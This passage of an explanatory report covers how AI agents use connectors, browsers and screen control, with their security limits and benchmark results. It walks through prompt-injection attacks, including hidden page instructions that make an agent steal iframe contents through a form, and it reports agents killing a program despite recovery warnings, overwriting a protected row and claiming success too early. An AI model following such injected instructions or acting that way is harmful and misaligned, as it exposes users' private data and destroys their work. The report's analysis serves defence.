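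One of OpenAI's examples is signing in to a utility account to compare plans. The user types the password, which the model never sees. The agent can then open the same account pages as the user. It needs only the page with the plans, but it may also be able to switch plans, change the payment details or cancel the service. The website can't detect that the user wanted only a comparison, because the session cookie doesn't record the task.

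If the password is hidden from the agent, the agent can't leak it, so nobody can try it on the user's other accounts. The agent also can't start a new session alone after the current one ends, or make major changes, such as setting a new email address, on websites that ask for the password again first. But an attacker who misleads an agent that is already signed in usually doesn't need the password.

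The session also stays open after the task ends. If someone signs in to an electricity account on Monday to compare plans, and the agent encounters a prompt injection during an unrelated task on Thursday, the agent may still have access to that account. Voorhees found that he stayed signed in to ChatGPT's cloud browser after using it on his iPhone and could use the same sessions from his Mac. This is convenient, but it means that closing a conversation does not sign the user out. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) argues that the stored session is the greater concern, because anyone who has its cookie can enter the account without a password or a second factor. Users can end a session by clearing the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

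A connector with a read-only scope would have handled the comparison more safely, but few websites offer a read-only way to sign in. When a task requires a login, Anthropic recommends using a dedicated account with few privileges and having a person confirm any change to the account. This works well for business software in which an administrator can create a restricted user, but it is rarely possible with a personal bank or a household's energy supplier.

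OpenAI took a stricter approach to payments in November. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet for "dots", personal assistants that can act without waiting for a request. Wallet hides the user's card details from the agent and gives the shop substitute details. The user reviews the shop, the items and the total, and authorises each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, so the agent can't use one approval to buy something else. A website login has no equivalent limit. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before consequential actions on websites, but only if the agent recognises them as consequential.

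### How an agent carries data between websites

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is roughly a website's address, the part of a link that identifies a particular bank, for example. Scripts from one origin can't read another origin's pages or cookies unless that site allows it. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read the account balance on a bank's page in the next.

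The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages but not the person using the browser, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent that operates the browser can do the same. It reads the bank's page, the text goes into the model's input, and the model can then enter it in a form on another site. The policy doesn't apply because the browser handles these steps as ordinary reading and typing.

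Users often want an agent to carry information from one site to another. Planning a dinner, for example, can mean reading the ingredients on a recipe site and adding them to a supermarket basket. This becomes dangerous when the content of a web page, rather than the user's request, determines what information the agent carries and where it sends it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed how an attack could work within a single tab:

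1. The user visits the attacker's page, which loads a page from a sensitive site in an iframe.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise what is on the screen.
3. Hidden instructions tell the agent to include the contents of the iframe and to enter the summary in a form on the attacker's page.
4. The agent obeys, and the form submits itself and sends the private text to the attacker.

The researchers carried out the whole theft on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's former browser, in agent mode. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, they found the conditions that would allow the same theft if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

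This version of the attack works only if the sensitive site allows other pages to embed it and has a fairly loose cookie policy, and many banks and mail services don't permit embedding. The attack can also run the other way, with a malicious advertisement stealing from the page around it. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That is a fair point about how often the attack would succeed, but it doesn't answer the objection that a barrier enforced by the browser had come to depend on a model's judgement.

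The researchers particularly warned users about Claude for Chrome because an extension can, for example, insert JavaScript into web pages. They judged the AI features in Brave, Edge and Firefox safer but more limited. These tests predate Claude's built-in browser and ChatGPT's cloud browser. A separate browser with few logins gives an attacker less to steal, but the agent can still carry data between any two sites the user signs in to there.

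According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks the user to verify a request when a site's tool requests information from outside the current page. ChatGPT also reviews the information that each call would send. These checks apply only to site tools, so an agent that types the same information into an ordinary form relies on ChatGPT's other safeguards.

### Google's origin sets

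Google has tried to restore some of the separation in the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes agent origin sets, a design for the Gemini agent in Chrome. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of origins. The agent may only read from origins on the first list, but it may also click and type on those on the second.

For the dinner, the recipe site would go on the read-only list and the supermarket on the read-write list. If a comment under the recipe told the agent to open the user's bank, which is on neither list, a separate component called the gating function would have to approve the bank's site first. The gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task and doesn't receive untrusted web content, so the comment can't influence it directly. Chrome can also withhold content from the model, so an advertisement from an origin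 on neither list never reaches the agent.

Web addresses need their own rule because an agent can leak data just by opening one. An attacker could ask the agent to visit a link that ends with the user's account number, and the attacker's server would record the number when the request arrived. Chrome therefore uses a fixed rule, rather than a model's judgment, to limit model-written addresses to known, public ones.

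Parker acknowledges that the first version tracked only the read-write list, so it didn't yet distinguish read-only sites from those where the agent may also type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests about two months after his post and still found the conditions for a cross-site attack in Chrome with Gemini, although they didn't demonstrate a theft there.

Even in the full design, the gating function can misjudge which sites a task needs. A broad request, such as "sort out my travel expenses", could justify access to a mailbox, a bank and an employer's expense system. Once all three are on the read-write list, the origin sets no longer stop the agent from moving data between them.

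They also don't stop an attack that stays on one site. The theft described for the mail connector would also work in webmail, where every step would take place on an origin the task requires. Chrome would have to stop this with its other defences. It scans pages for injected instructions, uses a second model to check each action against the user's goal, and is meant to ask the user before sending a message.

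## Screen control: acting through screenshots, mouse and keyboard

Some programs, such as phone simulators, hardware control panels and in-house software, have neither a connector nor a website. To use them, an agent has to look at the screen and work the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's guide to screen control in the command-line version of Claude Code, *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, calls this the broadest and slowest way for Claude to interact with a program.

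Connector scopes and lists of allowed websites don't limit what an agent does inside a desktop program. On the user's own computer, the main protection is a set of rules about which programs the agent may access and how.

### From screenshot to click

In Claude Code, a click on a 16-inch MacBook Pro at its native resolution goes through these steps:

1. The harness captures the screen, which is 3456 pixels wide and 2234 high.
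2. It shrinks the image to about 1372×887 and sends it to the model.
3. Claude finds the button it wants in the small image and replies with a click at, say, (512, 300).
4. The harness converts this position back to the real screen and clicks there.
5. The harness takes another screenshot so Claude can check the result.

The conversion in step 4 multiplies each number by the ratio of the two image sizes, about 2.52:

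```
x = 512 × 3456 / 1372 ≈ 1290
y = 300 × 2234 /  887 ≈  756
```

The click therefore lands near (1290, 756). If the harness skipped the conversion, it would click at (512, 300) on the real screen, much too far up and to the left. Anthropic tells developers that this is the usual cause of clicks that always miss in the same direction. Macs with Retina displays place the pointer on a grid with half as many positions in each direction as the screen has pixels, so the harness must also halve the result, to about (645, 378).

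Shrinking the image makes small controls harder to hit. A close button 24 pixels wide on the screen is less than 10 pixels wide in the image. If Claude aims for the button's centre and is off by 5 pixels in the image, the click lands almost 13 pixels from the centre on the screen, just outside the button. The image also keeps only about one pixel in six, so file names and other small text can become unreadable.

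Developers can give Claude a zoom tool that captures part of the screen at full resolution, which helps it read a label or tell two similar icons apart. Claude must still give the click's position in pixels of the full screenshot, so zooming doesn't let it specify that position more precisely. Those pixels are small enough for nearly any button, so missed clicks usually happen because Claude misjudges where the button is.

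Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* begins its advice with resolution and scaling. Recent Claude models accept images about three times as large as the one in this example. Claude Code has no setting for image size, though, so its users can only enlarge the text or controls inside the program. Developers who run the agent on a virtual display can instead choose a small display, such as 1280×720, and send screenshots without shrinking them.

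Desktop programs often have accessibility trees too, but these can be slow to generate. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) gave Agent S2 both the tree and the screenshot on one task per program. Generating the tree took 3 to 26 seconds. With the tree, the agent's steps rose from 21 to 50, the maximum allowed, in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, but fell from 49 to 17 in the image editor GIMP. Single tasks can't establish an average, but a desktop program's tree clearly doesn't always make a task quicker the way a web page's tree can.

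### Several actions at once

Every round of this cycle needs a call to the model, so Claude can save time by taking several actions per round. To post the Slack message from the earlier example, it might respond to one screenshot by clicking the text box, typing "Running ten minutes late", pressing Return and taking a new screenshot.

A batch must stop at the first failure because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. Typed text goes wherever the last click put the cursor, so if the click fails and the harness types anyway, the text could end up in another program. Anthropic requires the harness to mark the remaining actions as not executed, so Claude knows where the batch stopped and can make a new plan.

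This rule catches only failures that the harness can detect, such as a click position outside the screen. Suppose a notification from another conversation covers the text box just before the click. The click opens that conversation, and the harness reports "OK" because the mouse did click. The harness then types the message and presses Return, which sends it to the wrong person. If Claude had taken a screenshot after the click, it could have noticed the mistake before typing.

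Batching several actions into one reply saves a good deal of time. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on short desktop tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 127 seconds per task with batching and 183 seconds when limited to one action per reply, and earned the same score both ways.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested batching on much longer tasks, where it cut Claude Opus 4.8's rounds from about 190 per task to 103. The model completed 20.6% of the tasks with batching and 18.5% without, a difference of about two tasks. These results suggest that batching reduces accuracy little, if at all, in a test environment. They may understate the risk on a real desktop, because the screen keeps moving in only 6 of the 108 tasks, and new messages or other changes arrive partway through in only 10.

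The number of actions an agent can safely take from one screenshot depends on the program. Abhyankar and colleagues grouped by hand the steps that a person could perform from a single screenshot. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 actions, which fit into 4.5 groups because the cells stay in place. Chrome tasks averaged 5.8 actions in 4.3 groups because many clicks change the page.

### Which programs Claude may touch

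On a Mac, Claude Code needs two system permissions for screen control. Accessibility lets it click and type, and Screen Recording lets it see the screen. ChatGPT's desktop app needs the same two, according to OpenAI. Both permissions apply across programs, so macOS doesn't confine the agent to a single program. Any narrower limit comes from the AI company's own software.

The first time Claude needs a program in a Claude Code session, the user sees a prompt that names the program, lists any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and shows how many other programs Claude Code will hide. Approval expires when the session ends. ChatGPT users can also approve programs permanently and withdraw approval in the settings.

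Requiring approval for each program keeps the agent out of software that the task doesn't need. Inside an approved program, though, the agent can usually do whatever the user could. Someone who lets Claude use a calendar program to move one meeting also lets it delete the others. A connector without a tool for deleting events would prevent this.

Claude Code sets tighter limits for some kinds of program and adds warnings for others:

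| Program | What Claude can do once the user approves it | Extra warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and trading platforms | Look only | None listed |
| Terminals and code editors | Look and click | Equivalent to shell access |
| Finder, the Mac's file manager | Everything | Can read or write any file |
| System Settings | Everything | Can change system settings |
| Other programs | Everything | None listed |

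The look-only rule for browsers stops Claude from using screen control to click through the user's signed-in accounts. To act on a website, Claude has to use browser control, where the rules about sites apply. Claude can still read whatever page is open, so the rule doesn't keep private information out of screenshots or protect Claude from instructions hidden on the page.

The click-only rule for terminals prevents one way of bypassing the sandbox. Claude Code can sandbox the shell commands that Claude runs through its own command tool, but a command typed into the user's terminal window would run outside that sandbox, with the user's full rights. Claude can still cause damage by clicking, for example by pressing "Run" on a destructive script in a code editor. This may be why Anthropic warns users that approving such a program is equivalent to giving shell access.

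Cowork blocks some investment, trading and cryptocurrency programs by default, and users can add others to a blocklist. It automatically denies Claude's requests to use any blocked program. For a banking program, blocking is safer than prompting for approval, because a user who is used to approving prompts can't let Claude in by mistake. Anthropic also trains Claude not to trade shares or enter sensitive data, but tells users not to rely on this training instead of blocking sensitive programs. The command-line version of Claude Code has no blocklist yet.

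### Sharing the computer with the agent

Several other limits deal with the fact that the agent works on a desktop that someone else is using.

While Claude works, the command-line version of Claude Code hides every visible program the user hasn't approved, then restores them when Claude finishes its turn. A misplaced click then can't land in a private chat, and the chat doesn't appear in screenshots. The terminal window running the session stays visible to the user, but the harness leaves it out of the screenshots so that its text, including Claude's own output, can't return to the model as new screen content.

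Only one Claude session can control the computer at a time. Otherwise, one agent could move the pointer or switch windows between another agent's screenshot and its click. A session keeps control until it exits, even if its task has finished, so a user may have to close it before starting a task in another session.

Pressing Esc stops Claude immediately, whatever program is in front. Claude Code intercepts the keypress, so an attacker can't use a prompt injection to make Claude dismiss a warning by pressing Esc. Stopping Claude doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending a message earlier in a batch.

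In Cowork on macOS 15 and later, by contrast, Claude works in background windows by default, without taking over the pointer or keyboard, and generally waits while the user is typing. It asks before using the full screen for the first time in a session. Working in the background prevents the user and the agent from interfering with each other, for example when text the user is typing ends up in the agent's spreadsheet. The user can also more easily stop watching, which makes Esc less useful.

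### How one program can affect another

Rules about programs control where the agent may click, but they can't control everything that happens as a result. In an example from Anthropic, a user has approved a mail program but not Chrome. Claude clicks a link in an email, and the operating system opens it in Chrome. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

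Hiding the window protects the contents of the page but doesn't stop the visit, which may be all an attacker needs. Some links take effect as soon as they open, for example by confirming a change to an account, and Chrome may open them with the user's logins. An attacker could send such a link with a note telling Claude to click it. If Claude clicked it, it would affect a website through a browser it had no permission to use.

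Other ordinary actions can have similar effects, even though Claude stays within the approved program. If Claude saves a document in a folder that syncs with a cloud service, the service uploads it. If Claude opens a file from Finder, macOS starts the program that normally handles that type of file.

Users should therefore consider what a program can trigger as well as what it contains. A mail program or file manager has much wider effects than a calculator, even if the agent only clicks in it. When a developer runs screen control inside a VM, links open in the VM's own browser, which doesn't have to hold any of the user's logins.

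### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

The best-known test of screen control is OSWorld (2024), a set of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains how a task runs. The agent receives an instruction and a VM in a prepared state, with certain files and windows open. It uses the screen, mouse and keyboard until it finishes or reaches a step limit. A script then checks the VM's final state, and the agent either passes or fails.

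When Anthropic introduced screen control in October 2024, Claude completed 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks. Anthropic's *developing computer use* reports 7.7% for the next-best model of the same kind and 70% to 75% for people. By 2026, several models had exceeded the human reference score of 72.4%. Developers reported scores between 78.7% and 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

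However, OSWorld's tasks take a person only about two minutes and rarely involve more than one or two programs. Yuan and colleagues released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test longer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and three-quarters of them can involve two or more programs or services.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds the receipts in a mailbox, checks them against bank charges and gets the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email changes the situation while the agent is working. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before submitting. A simulated user answers such questions.

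The tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, so agents can get partial credit for the checkpoints they pass. The full completion score counts only tasks the agent got entirely right. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in the original paper, with 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit. It earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. GPT-5.5 came close on partial credit, with 49.5%, but fully completed only 13.0% of the tasks.

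For most users, full completion is a more useful measure than partial credit. The finance department will still return an expense claim that has the right receipts but the wrong account code. Partial credit is better for comparing agents that all fail to finish.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than about two and three-quarter hours. Even among tasks that a person could do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents.

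The agents could generally click and type well enough. Their failures more often came from forgetting a requirement, overlooking a message that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked, or submitting their work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. Timing also caused failures. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement kept moving across the screen, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

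OSWorld 2.0 lets agents write code and edit files directly as well as use the graphical interface, so it doesn't measure screen control alone. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code and direct edits, while Opus 4.7 spent about half. Working this way sometimes caused the failure. In a purchasing task, for example, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row.

Some shortcuts also raise safety concerns. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. In one run, an agent responded to an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice by repeatedly killing the program and ignoring its document recovery warnings, which might have lost the unsaved work of a person watching. An approval that covers the whole program doesn't prevent this kind of damage.

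### Newer scores that don't compare

OpenAI has reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That score probably includes partial credit, while Opus 4.8's 20.6% counts only fully completed tasks, so the two figures don't show that success more than tripled in three months.

Tests by Aggarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University support this reading. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored about 67% at its medium reasoning setting, 75.0% at high and 76.9% at extra high. These scores include partial credit, so the nearest comparison is Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Even that comparison is rough, because they used 52 tasks, chosen from 63 of the original 108, and their own standard set-up.

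Astra is very likely a large improvement, since the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points at the two higher settings. But its average of 77% partial credit doesn't measure how often it finishes a long task. The same average could come from an agent that completes most tasks and fails badly on the rest, which users would much prefer, or from one that leaves a few mistakes in nearly every task.

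The leading models now have similar scores on the original OSWorld. On a sample of 50 tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues reported 91.6% for both Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 87.6% for Claude Opus 5 at a low reasoning setting. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates the best agents well.

### Extra steps and delay

In 2025, agents were often far slower than people. Abhyankar and colleagues describe one that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. They timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. Taking screenshots and performing actions took up only about 1% to 3% of the time. Most of the rest was calls to large models, which planned each step and judged the results. Later steps took up to three times as long as early ones because the agents sent the model the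 full task history each time.

Inaccurate clicks added to the delay. GTA1 used one model to decide what to click and a smaller one to locate it on the screen. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the first model chose correctly but the second kept giving the wrong coordinates. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, the agent spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops. In the worst loop, it clicked around the tab bar instead of the settings for 27 minutes, which cost $8.47.

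OSWorld-Human is best known for reporting that even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Abhyankar and colleagues got this range by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by two efficiency scores, 15.6% and 9.6%, rather than by counting steps directly. The efficiency scores also penalise steps spent on failed tasks. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software, cites the range as 1.4 to 2.7 times, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. In its own tests, agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

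Agents have become much faster since. At its low reasoning setting, Astra averaged 90 seconds per task on the sample of OSWorld tasks, which is roughly human speed. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, it averaged about 15 minutes and $7.39 per task at its high setting. These averages include tasks that Astra got partly wrong, so they don't measure the time to a correct result. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, matched Astra's score on the short OSWorld tasks but took 4.4 times as long.

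More reasoning can save time if it prevents mistakes. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%, and its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At the low setting, the model often repeated actions that had already failed.

Faster screenshots made Astra slower. The researchers built a system that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, instead of the usual two to three seconds, and Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The usual delay had given programs time to respond. Without it, the screenshot Astra received after opening a "Save As" window, for example, arrived before the window had appeared, so Astra had to ask for another.

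Speed also affects how well a person can supervise. At its low setting, Astra completes a short task in about six batches, or one every 15 seconds. To stop a mistake, a person has to notice it and press Esc within that time, but a single batch may already have clicked, typed and sent.

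## Choosing between the three routes and falling back

Screen control can reach almost any program, but it is slow and leaves a person little time to stop a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have their agents try other routes first. Falling back to another route lets an agent finish more tasks, but it can also let the agent bypass limits that applied to the previous route.

### The documented orders

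| Product | Order |
|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Connector, browser, screen |
| Claude Code | MCP server, shell, browser, screen |
| ChatGPT Work in the cloud | Connected app, cloud browser |

In Claude Code, the browser step applies only if the user has set up Claude in Chrome. ChatGPT Work's order is looser than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's July 2026 help page for the cloud browser, ChatGPT "may" use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can complete the task directly.

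The companies also describe the trigger for a fallback differently. In Anthropic's order for Cowork, Claude moves to the browser when there is no connector for the job. OpenAI's wording covers any task that a connected app "cannot complete", which includes tasks where the app fails halfway. Falling back after a halfway failure is riskier than falling back because there is no connector, since the failed attempt may already have changed something.

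The agent may also overlook connectors that the user hasn't installed. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) describes asking for flights and hotels. ChatGPT Work searched the web but didn't suggest any of the several travel plugins that were available but not installed. It didn't offer Expedia's plugin even when Shlok named the company.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Most of this order appears to be guidance to the model. Anthropic describes no check that would stop Claude from using a browser signed in to Slack when it also has a Slack connector.

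Agents don't reliably follow such guidance. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses and five models on one software task. Only 6 of 21 runs relied exclusively on the attached MCP tools.

An enforced limit applies whatever the model does. For example, Claude Code's look-only rule for browsers holds even if a web page has misled Claude. So if the user hasn't set up Claude in Chrome, Claude can't fall back on screen control to click through a website. The click-only rule for terminals similarly prevents Claude from typing commands through screen control.

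These rules enforce the lower part of the order. To make Claude use a connector instead of the service's website, an administrator would have to block the website or switch the browser off.

### Where the shell fits

A shell runs typed commands, which can start programs, process files or send requests over a network. Anthropic puts the shell between connectors and the browser in the order in which Claude Code tries its tools.

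Precision is a good reason to give the shell this position. One command can rename 300 files without the agent finding any of them on a screen. *HybridCUA* (2026) points out that the shell, unlike predefined tools, isn't limited to functions that someone built in advance.

The same flexibility means that the order doesn't run neatly from narrow to broad authority. An agent that moves from a calendar connector to an unrestricted shell can reach every file its user can. A sandbox can reduce this access only until the agent falls back to the screen.

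It is also unclear whether connectors should always come before the shell. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared models given the same capabilities through MCP tools and through commands. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the small model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, MCP scored higher, 64.4 to 59.5. Any fixed order will therefore sometimes put the worse interface first.

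### The argument for the order

The case for starting with connectors and falling back when necessary has four premises:

1. Structured calls are more reliable than clicks.
2. Connectors give the agent narrower authority.
3. The agent needs the lower tiers for tasks that connectors can't do.
4. The agent picks the right tier.

### Are structured calls more reliable?

Early evidence favoured structured calls over browsing. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents based on GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark that includes working copies of a shop, a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. An agent that only browsed completed 14.8% of the tasks. An agent that wrote code to call the sites' application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions a service offers to other programs, completed 29.2%. A hybrid agent that could do both completed 38.9%.

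The advantage of API calls over browsing depended on the site. On GitLab, which had 988 API functions, success rose from 12.8% with browsing to 43.9% with API calls. On the shop's administration pages, API calls did slightly worse than browsing. The comparison somewhat favours the API agent, because it could run code to sort and count what it found.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, explain why API calls should be more dependable than clicking through an interface. Developers can test an API and keep old versions working, while a redesigned page can confuse an agent that relies on its layout. Clicking also takes more steps, each of which can go wrong. They compare the two approaches conceptually and don't report measured success rates.

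*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to the desktop benchmark OSWorld and let agents choose between a tool and a mouse or keyboard action at every step. With a limit of 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 13.3% to 27.2%. About nine-tenths of this gain came from the 250 of 361 tasks that reviewers thought a tool could speed up.

However, these tools suited the tasks unusually well. The researchers had an AI model solve OSWorld tasks in code and turned 72 working solutions into candidate tools. Reviewers removed candidates that were useful for only one task, but the rest were still based on known tasks, whereas developers of an ordinary connector don't know in advance what users will ask for.

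*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, challenges the premise. It gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Some agents could only use the screen. Others had to use ready-made commands for each program, called skills, and were told not to edit the output files directly. Both groups had the same goals, starting states and final checks. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen but only 24.3% through commands. The best command agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%.

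The main problem was incomplete skills. In a sample of 80 failures by GPT-5.5, nearly 94% came mainly from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. When the researchers repaired these gaps, the pass rate for commands rose to 69.3%, about 10 points above the best screen agent. They used the benchmark's own checks to decide what to repair, so they treat 69.3% as an upper bound.

*OpenComputer* (2026) also found higher pass rates for screen agents, on 343 tasks. Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark from OpenComputer's tasks, so the two results aren't independent. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found the reverse on phones, where every command-line agent beat every screen agent and the command-line agents took about half as many steps. But the researchers had chosen their 45 tasks to favour the command line.

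Structured calls therefore seem more reliable when the required function exists and works as described. Otherwise, a good screen agent can do better. The evidence that structured calls are faster is more consistent. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 using commands averaged 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for GPT-5.4 using the screen. Connectors for services like Slack may have fewer gaps than these skills, but neither benchmark tested them.

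### Do connectors narrow the agent's authority?

Zhang and colleagues point out that a service can set access rules and usage limits for each API function. An agent that clicks through an interface may reach privileged or destructive functions by accident.

But an agent's authority includes everything it can reach by any route. As in the mail example, a narrow connector doesn't protect a mailbox that the agent can also open in a signed-in browser, because an attacker may get it to use the browser instead.

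A narrow connector still prevents some accidents in the many tasks that use only that connector. It protects much less against attacks unless software also restricts the other routes.

### Does the agent need the lower tiers?

Websites usually offer people far more functions than their APIs offer programs, as *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues. Song and colleagues examined 100 WebArena tasks and found that APIs alone couldn't solve 50 of them.

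In one task, an agent had to delete all the negative reviews of a product. The API had no function for this, and an agent that only browsed needed too many steps. The hybrid agent used the API to find the product's page and then deleted the reviews in the browser.

One could instead build better connectors. When Song and colleagues added 13 functions to the 18 that WebArena's forum offered, the API agent's success rate there rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. Zhou and colleagues' repairs had a similar effect.

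That would reduce the need for fallback, but someone has to build and maintain the functions for every program. Some companies also restrict outside access. Zhang and colleagues note that this is common with mobile apps, whose developers want to keep control of their platforms. So the agent will still need lower tiers for some tasks, but that doesn't mean it should switch to them without asking.

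### Does the agent pick the right tier?

An agent that always chose the better route would gain from extra tools or, at worst, ignore them. Several studies have found that adding tools can make agents less successful:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7% | 43.5% | Hu and colleagues |
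| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 48.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 30.5% | 34.5% | Fan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, non-reasoning | 25.4% | 19.5% | Fan and colleagues |

*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude 4 Sonnet that conflict with the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues left out tasks that are impossible by design, which may explain part of the difference. Their own small model, ToolCUA-8B, benefited from the tools after they trained it to choose when to use them. In the final training stage, successful attempts earned an extra reward if the model used tools where they helped and avoided them where they didn't. Shorter attempts also earned a larger reward.

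In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version without explicit reasoning often ignored tools, got their names wrong or claimed success too early.

Even the reasoning version rarely used its tools. It called a tool in 55 of 309 tasks, or 23.9% of the 230 tasks where a suitable tool was available. It used no tools in the media player VLC, where they could have helped with 16 of 17 tasks.

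In OSWorld-MCP, Jia and colleagues' "tool invocation rate" is the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded and also chose correctly whether to use a tool, using one where it would help and none where it wouldn't. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate was 36.3%. It succeeded in 43.3% of tasks, which was the highest rate it could have had, so it chose correctly in about 84% of its successes. Fan and colleagues incorrectly cite the 36.3% as the share of tasks in which even strong models used tools.

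Using tools more often doesn't necessarily help. When Fan and colleagues rewarded their model for calling tools, it used spreadsheet tools about ten times as often but didn't solve more of the held-out tasks, because it hadn't learned to use the tools well.

These models are small or more than a year old, and the latest ones probably choose better. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models code, accessibility trees and the screen, and let them choose which to use. With this setup, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.2% of tasks on the full OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, up from 31.4% in its official result, and cost 20% less. The comparison changes the whole interface, so it doesn't measure how often the model chose the right route.

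Wang and colleagues also found that models differed in how they divided the work. Agents often looked at a screenshot and then acted through the accessibility tree. In a run from *WeaveBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 changed one desktop setting by clicking and checked it with a command. It then changed ten more settings with commands and returned to the screen for the screenshots the task required. Good agents may therefore do better by combining routes than by working down a fixed list.

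### How fallback changes the success rate

Suppose each task has one best route, and the agent always finds it. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Route | Share of tasks | Success rate | Completed | Attempted but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | 60% | 95% | 57% | 3% |
| Browser | 30% | 80% | 24% | 6% |
| Screen | 10% | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 87% | 13% |

With fallback, the agent completes 87% of the tasks. With connectors alone, it completes 57%, which makes a strong case for the lower tiers.

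But the share of tasks the agent attempts and gets wrong also rises, from 3% to 13%. With connectors alone, the agent leaves 40% of tasks untouched, and the user can do them by hand. A failed attempt, however, may leave a half-finished form or a message to the wrong person.

Poor choices of route reduce the benefit. If the agent did half of the connector tasks in the browser instead, where it succeeds 80% of the time, its overall success rate would fall from 87% to 82.5%.

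The number of steps also matters. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its success rate over *n* steps is 0.99 to the power of *n*:

```
 5 steps:  0.99^5  ≈ 0.95
50 steps:  0.99^50 ≈ 0.61
```

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed 95% of the time if the task took five steps with a connector, but 61% of the time if the task took fifty steps on the screen. To reach 95% over fifty steps, it would have to get about 99.9% of them right.

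This calculation understates the success rate of agents that catch and repair their mistakes. An agent that repaired half of them would succeed about 78% of the time over fifty steps. Fewer steps also don't guarantee better results, because a wrong tool call can do more damage than a wrong click. In Hu and colleagues' tests, tools cut Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average from 23.3 steps to 19.1, but its success rate fell by 13.5 points.

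### Repeating an action that already succeeded

Falling back after a failure can make an agent do something twice. Suppose a user asks it to pay a supplier's invoice:

1. The agent calls the payment connector.
2. The service makes the payment, but its confirmation gets lost and the connector reports a timeout.
3. The agent assumes that the payment failed and opens the supplier's website.
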